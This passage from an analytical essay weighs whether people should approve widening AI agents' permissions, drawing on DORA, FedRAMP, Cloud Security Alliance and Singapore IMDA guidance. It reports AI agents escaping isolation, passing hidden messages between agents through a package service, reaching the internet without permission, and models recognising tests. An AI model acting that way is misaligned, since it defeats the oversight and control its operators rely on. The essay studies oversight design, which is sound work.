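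The evidence that boards cause delays is good, but the surveys could easily have missed failures that boards prevented. The inference from changes to permission grants is also weak. A grant is a change by definition, but that definition covers everything from correcting a spelling mistake to letting an agent delete a database, and DORA asked its respondents about delivering software. The conclusion also goes further than the evidence, which is about external approval. The person who signs off could be a colleague on the team that runs the agent, and DORA recommends review by colleagues.

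Still, some of the reasons why boards do badly with code apply to grants as well.

### What carries over

An approver far from the work knows little about what a permission makes possible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the agents wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through Artifactory.

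Like Cloudflare's permission change, a request for "access to the package service" would have looked harmless. A manager would probably have approved it, since most programming work needs packages. An engineer who ran the service would have been more likely to know that agents could leave files there for one another.

Sending every request through the same review also wastes attention. A manager may get the same form whether the request is to let an agent read the office calendar or pay suppliers. DORA warns that under a uniform process, people can't focus on the changes that most need attention.

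Slow approval encourages large requests. If each approval takes a fortnight, a team will sensibly ask at once for everything its agent might need over the next year. Slow approval of software changes leads to bigger releases for the same reason. An approver of permissions also has to consider how they combine. Reading customer records and emailing people outside the company are both ordinary permissions, but an agent with both can send the records out. Going from 5 permissions to 15 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 105.

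Excess permissions are also easy to overlook once granted. Engineers reverse a bundled release when it breaks something, but an unused permission causes no fault, so nobody has a reason to remove it until something goes wrong.

### Where a grant differs from a software change

A software team may release several changes a day, whereas a company might widen a particular agent's permissions a few times a year. At that rate, waiting a week for each approval adds little delay overall, and the approver has time to read each request.

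This advantage could disappear as companies use more agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists "agent sprawl" as a risk, meaning that agents multiply without central management. A company with 500 agents that each need four permission grants a year would have 2,000 requests, or about eight every working day.

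A grant can also remain in force after the facts it was based on have changed. A reviewer of a code change can read the code that will run, but a grant covers future actions that nobody has seen. The company may later replace the model inside the agent and leave the permissions as they were, so the new model would have access that was approved for the old one. A grant that lapses whenever the model changes would avoid this but require more reviews.

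The harm an agent causes can also be harder to reverse. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but that doesn't restore deleted records or recover money that has left the company. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where mistakes are easy to correct, with one that emails people outside the organisation, where they aren't. Automated gates for software rely heavily on reversing bad changes, so they offer less protection against harm that can't be undone. A change failure rate doesn't account for severity either, so a lost database and a wrongly booked meeting room would each count as one failure.

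The last difference is that the agent's record covers only drafts that a clerk checked. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself. When the online shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £50, it increases both, because the agent can now pay and the clerk no longer checks each decision. Several months of good drafts show that the agent usually proposes sensible refunds. They don't show what happens once dishonest customers learn that software pays without a clerk and start tailoring their complaints to it.

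### When a sign-off is worth its cost

Whether these differences justify a sign-off depends on how much is at stake and how often the approver is right. Suppose a company already runs automated checks on every request, and let:

- **p** be the chance that a grant is unsafe even though it passed the checks
- **s** be the share of those unsafe grants that the approver refuses
- **L** be the loss if an unsafe grant goes ahead
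- **c** be the cost of reviewing a request
- **f** be the share of safe grants that the approver wrongly refuses
- **D** be the cost of refusing a safe grant, such as the work the agent would have done

Without a sign-off, the company expects to lose p × L per request. A sign-off saves the share s of that loss. In return, the company pays c every time, and it pays D whenever the approver refuses a safe grant, which happens with probability (1 − p) × f. A sign-off therefore pays when:

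p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

Suppose a grant has a 2% chance of being unsafe (p), and an unsafe grant causes a $5 million loss (L). The expected loss without a sign-off is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. Suppose also that each review costs $5,000 (c) and that the approver wrongly refuses 10% of safe grants (f), at a cost of $20,000 each (D). The expected cost of requiring a sign-off is then $5,000 + 0.98 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $6,960. To break even, the approver must refuse at least 6,960 ÷ 100,000, or about 7%, of unsafe grants.

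The table shows variations on this example and adds a routine software change. For the software change, p is 1.2%, the rate at which non-major changes caused incidents in the FCA's sample. The other figures are invented. A failure costs $5,000, a review costs $100, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good changes at a cost of $200 each.

| Case | Expected loss without sign-off | Cost of sign-off | Share of unsafe requests the approver must refuse |
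|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 million grant | $100,000 | $6,960 | 7% |
| Same, but each request waits 12 days at $1,000 a day | $100,000 | $18,960 | 19% |
| Same as the first, but the loss is $500,000 | $10,000 | $6,960 | 70% |
| Same as the first, but better checks cut p to 0.1% | $5,000 | $6,998 | Impossible |
| Routine software change | $60 | $110 | Impossible |

For the routine change, even a reviewer who caught every bad change and never refused a good one would cost more than they saved. This is consistent with DORA's case against boards, but it doesn't apply to the $5 million grant. Sign-off on that grant would also stop being worth its cost if the automated checks became good enough. With the other figures unchanged, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved once p fell below about 0.14%.

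Nobody appears to have measured s for permission grants. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's planted commands, where people refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier had let through. That is slightly too few to break even in the $5 million example. However, those people were answering prompts in the middle of other work. At $100 an hour, a $5,000 review pays for 50 hours, enough for an engineer to try the agent with the new permission in a copy of the system.

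A company can measure s, the share of unsafe requests its own approvers refuse, by planting unsafe requests, which it would never carry out, among the real ones. If the approvers refused 5 of 20 planted requests, the true share would very probably be above 7%. An ordinary company could afford this test but not a trial large enough to measure incidents.

The rule also depends on p staying the same when a company introduces a sign-off. If teams ask for narrower permissions because they expect questions, p might fall from 2% to 1.5%, which would save an expected $25,000 per request even if the approver never refused anything. But teams might also check their own requests less carefully because somebody else will look. If p rose to 2.5% and the approver refused a tenth of unsafe grants, the expected loss would be $112,500 per request, compared with $100,000 without a sign-off.

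L is the hardest number to estimate, but a company can reduce it directly. Limits on the size and number of refunds cap what the shop can lose before somebody notices. Without them, granting a permission that sounds modest could cost the shop a lot of money.

### What 300 clean tasks can show

A company could instead widen an agent's permissions once the agent has completed enough tasks without a failure. The "rule of three" gives a rough idea of how many tasks are enough. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 tasks in a row without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. So after 300 tasks without a failure, 1% is a reasonable upper limit on the agent's failure rate, with 95% confidence.

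More generally, after n clean tasks the upper limit on the failure rate r is about 3 ÷ n. This comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for r, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The agent would need about 3,000 clean tasks to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

A 1% limit on the failure rate may be fine for small refunds, but not if a single failure could cost $5 million. Even after 3,000 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or an average of one such failure a year for an agent that does 1,000 tasks a year.

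The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that somebody would have noticed a failure. At the online shop, no payment went wrong because the clerk threw out bad drafts before they reached customers. The shop should still count each of those drafts as a failure, because counting only bad payments measures the agent and the clerk together, and the agent will soon work without the clerk.

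Most importantly, the limit applies only to tasks like the 300 the agent has done, under the permissions it had then. An agent that has read a database 300 times without trouble has had no opportunity to delete it. Some evaluations in 2026, including one the UK AI Security Institute reported in October, also found that models can recognise a test, so a clean record in testing may not predict how an agent behaves in real use.

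The shop could get more relevant evidence by letting the agent decide real refunds without paying them, then comparing its decisions with the clerk's. This would test the agent's judgement but not show how customers respond. To learn that, the shop could let the agent pay a small share of refunds, as a team would release new code to 1% of customers. Neither method works well for a permission the agent will rarely use, such as restoring a backup in an emergency, because collecting 300 cases might take years.

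### Notice in place of permission

The US government's FedRAMP programme, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has recently dropped much of its requirement for advance approval. The requirement covered changes to cloud services rather than agents' permissions, but the choice was similar. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* describes the old rule, under which a provider had to give 30 days' notice and get an official's approval before a significant change, such as adding an outside service. Agencies could suspend a provider that didn't seek approval.

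FedRAMP proposed replacing these requests with notifications in 2025. By that December, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025) allowed providers to make most significant changes without the government's advance approval. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which becomes compulsory for services that already have certification in 2027, subject to a grace period, sorts changes by their effect:

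- **Routine changes**, such as ordinary patches or new access tokens, need no notice.
- **Adaptive changes** need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes. One example is adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agencies' data to new services.
- **Transformative changes** need notice 30 business days before they start and again 10 business days before, with more notices afterwards. One example is a new AI feature that uses agencies' data in a different way.

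Each notice must include the name and title of the person who approved the change. FedRAMP therefore still requires a human sign-off for the more important changes, but it now comes from the provider, whose staff know the system better than the customer does. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. Changes that alter a service's certification class need a new assessment.

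FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says that the old advance-approval rule was one of the main reasons companies built separate versions of their services for the government. FedRAMP hoped that most providers on its older certification route would adopt notifications by the end of 2026. The move shows that a cautious government programme considers advance approval too burdensome. It doesn't show whether dropping approval was safe, because the announcement gives no figures for failures or security incidents under either system.

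### Promotion by stages

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, keeps more people involved. It gives agents job titles and sets conditions for promotion.

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum record for promotion to this level | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None | No promotion needed |
| Junior | Propose actions, which a person must approve | 2 weeks as an intern | Technical and business owners |
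| Senior | Act within limits and tell people afterwards | 4 weeks as a junior, over 95% accuracy | The same two and the security team |
| Principal | Act alone within a domain | 8 weeks as a senior, over 99% accuracy | The same three and a risk committee |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents, a security assessment and evidence that the agent is useful. Any significant incident automatically demotes a principal agent. People are therefore responsible for granting permissions, but removing them doesn't depend on someone being willing to act. This is sensible because a mistaken demotion usually does much less harm than a mistaken promotion.

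The refund agent would move from junior to senior, because the Cloud Security Alliance gives refunds within limits as an example of senior work. Its conditions for that step use the share of recommendations that people accept as a measure of accuracy, so an agent could pass the 95% threshold because its supervisors had stopped checking. Claude Code users accept 97% of prompts, and many of them may not be reading closely. The scheme also requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, only at the principal level, although a refund agent would face dishonest customers as soon as it could issue refunds.

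The minimum times are only loosely related to the amount of evidence. An agent that handled 40 tasks in eight weeks without error could still have a failure rate of about 7%. Handling 3,000 tasks without error in the same period would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

One advantage of a fixed wait is that it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum wait for new AI models, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During that time, a developer's staff could use the model only for safety testing. This would allow more time for slower problems to appear, including some that involve many agents or long tasks, and a manager in a hurry couldn't shorten it. An outside auditor could allow early use only to deal with a specific emergency.

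The Cloud Security Alliance's only evidence for its scheme is an account of one unnamed healthcare IT team. After a near miss with an automated process that had too many privileges, the team started an agent at the intern level and promoted it to junior. People approved over 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent was allowed to act without approval, which is the risky part of the scheme. MassiveScale.AI, which hosts the specification, also sells help with adopting it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (June 2026) adopts the same four levels in a broader system for governing agents.

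In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company widens access to whole models in stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model starts in an isolated research environment, then goes to staff for everyday work, and finally to the public. Before each move, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards. An internal safety group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

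Moving a model to staff use greatly widens its permissions. The model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before the move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of real work by its coding tool to see how the new model would behave. This partly solves the problem of an agent's old record, because OpenAI can see how the model handles staff work before giving it staff access.

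OpenAI also wants reviewers to have more than a list of test results. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim.

OpenAI's outcome evidence covers its monitoring but doesn't show whether its reviewers refuse the right models. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training used a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job. It has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nobody had given the agent internet access, so a sign-off on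 permissions would not have covered what it did.

### Keeping people for the irreversible actions

Singapore's framework relies less on a single decision about how far to trust an agent. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, launched the guidance in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May with feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and data in advance, introducing the agent gradually, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. At the online shop, the agent might refund small amounts by itself, while a clerk approves anything above £50.

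IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent and advises companies to check regularly whether their human approvers are still effective, for example by monitoring how often they override the agent and how long they take. Response times could reveal an approver who approves requests within two seconds. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, so planted requests would be a better test.

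A long clean record can make approvers less careful. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes automation bias as over-trust in a system that has been reliable. If an agent earns wider permissions through its record, approvers will consider the widest ones when that record looks best, which is also when this bias is likely to be strongest.

Dayos, a business automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, applied these ideas to an agent that handles the company's own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent resolves about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve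 the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

Dayos's ban on its agent changing permissions is a good precaution, because an agent that can widen its own access makes every other limit less reliable. The Cloud Security Alliance is more permissive and lists routine access requests as possible work for a principal agent. Dayos's treatment of access requests is questionable, because the person who confirms the agent's solution is the one who asked for help, and someone who receives too much access has little reason to complain. Dayos also treats these requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw the access after an audit, but by then the person may have read or copied confidential data.

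The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year on software licences and replaced its old system in 45 days. The study gives no error rate for any of the three groups of requests.

### Every grant, no grants or only the wide ones

The best argument for requiring a sign-off on every grant is that a person can weigh things that no automated check measures. An approver can ask whether the agent needs the permission at all, or whether the team wants it only because of a deadline. She may also know that the people who would clean up after a mistake are about to change jobs. Recording her name gives her a personal reason to look carefully. The decision is also partly a business decision, and DORA leaves those to boards. But nobody has shown that approvers refuse many unsafe grants, and a company with thousands of requests would soon exhaust its approvers.

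Automatic promotion works best when a company can widen a permission in small steps. The shop could let its agent issue refunds of up to £5, raise the limit after every 300 clean refunds, and suspend the permission after a serious error. Even if all of the first 300 refunds were wrong, the shop would lose at most £1,500, too little to justify much of a review. Teams would have no reason to ask for a year's permissions at once. Meta already does something similar with its coding agent's runbooks.

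But many permissions can't be widened in small steps. An agent either can or can't delete the backups, read medical records or turn off its own monitoring. Software could still count the tasks an agent completes without error before granting such a permission, but those tasks would be different from the ones the permission would allow. Small steps are also dangerous if the harm takes months to appear, because the agent might pass several limits before anyone noticed the first mistake.

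Requiring sign-off only for wide grants uses approvers' time where it is most valuable. Suppose a company gets 100 requests a year, each with a 2% chance of being unsafe. Ten of them are like the $5 million grant. Each of the other 90 could cost $20,000 if unsafe, and wrongly refusing one costs $1,000. Each review costs $5,000, and approvers refuse half of the unsafe requests and 10% of the safe ones.

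- Reviewing the ten wide grants saves $50,000 each and costs $6,960 each, a gain of about $430,000 a year.
- Reviewing the 90 narrow grants saves $200 each and costs about $5,100 each, a loss of about $441,000 a year.

If the company reviews every grant, the losses from reviewing narrow grants cancel out the whole benefit of reviewing wide ones. A cheaper review for narrow grants would reduce those losses, but at these figures even a $200 review would cost more than it saves.

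This makes a sign-off for wide grants the most defensible of the three policies, provided the company can tell which grants are wide. Risk scoring like Meta's might help, but a company would have few past grants to train a model on. A team could also avoid review by splitting one wide request into ten narrow ones, or by accident if it made narrow requests as its agent's work expanded. To prevent this, the company should judge the whole set of permissions the agent would have after the grant. Permission to send email would then count as wide if the agent can already read customer records.

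Some grants will still look narrow until they interact with another system, as the access change at Cloudflare did. Under this policy, those grants would never reach an approver, who might not recognise the danger anyway. The company therefore also needs spending limits, monitoring and a fast way to stop the agent.
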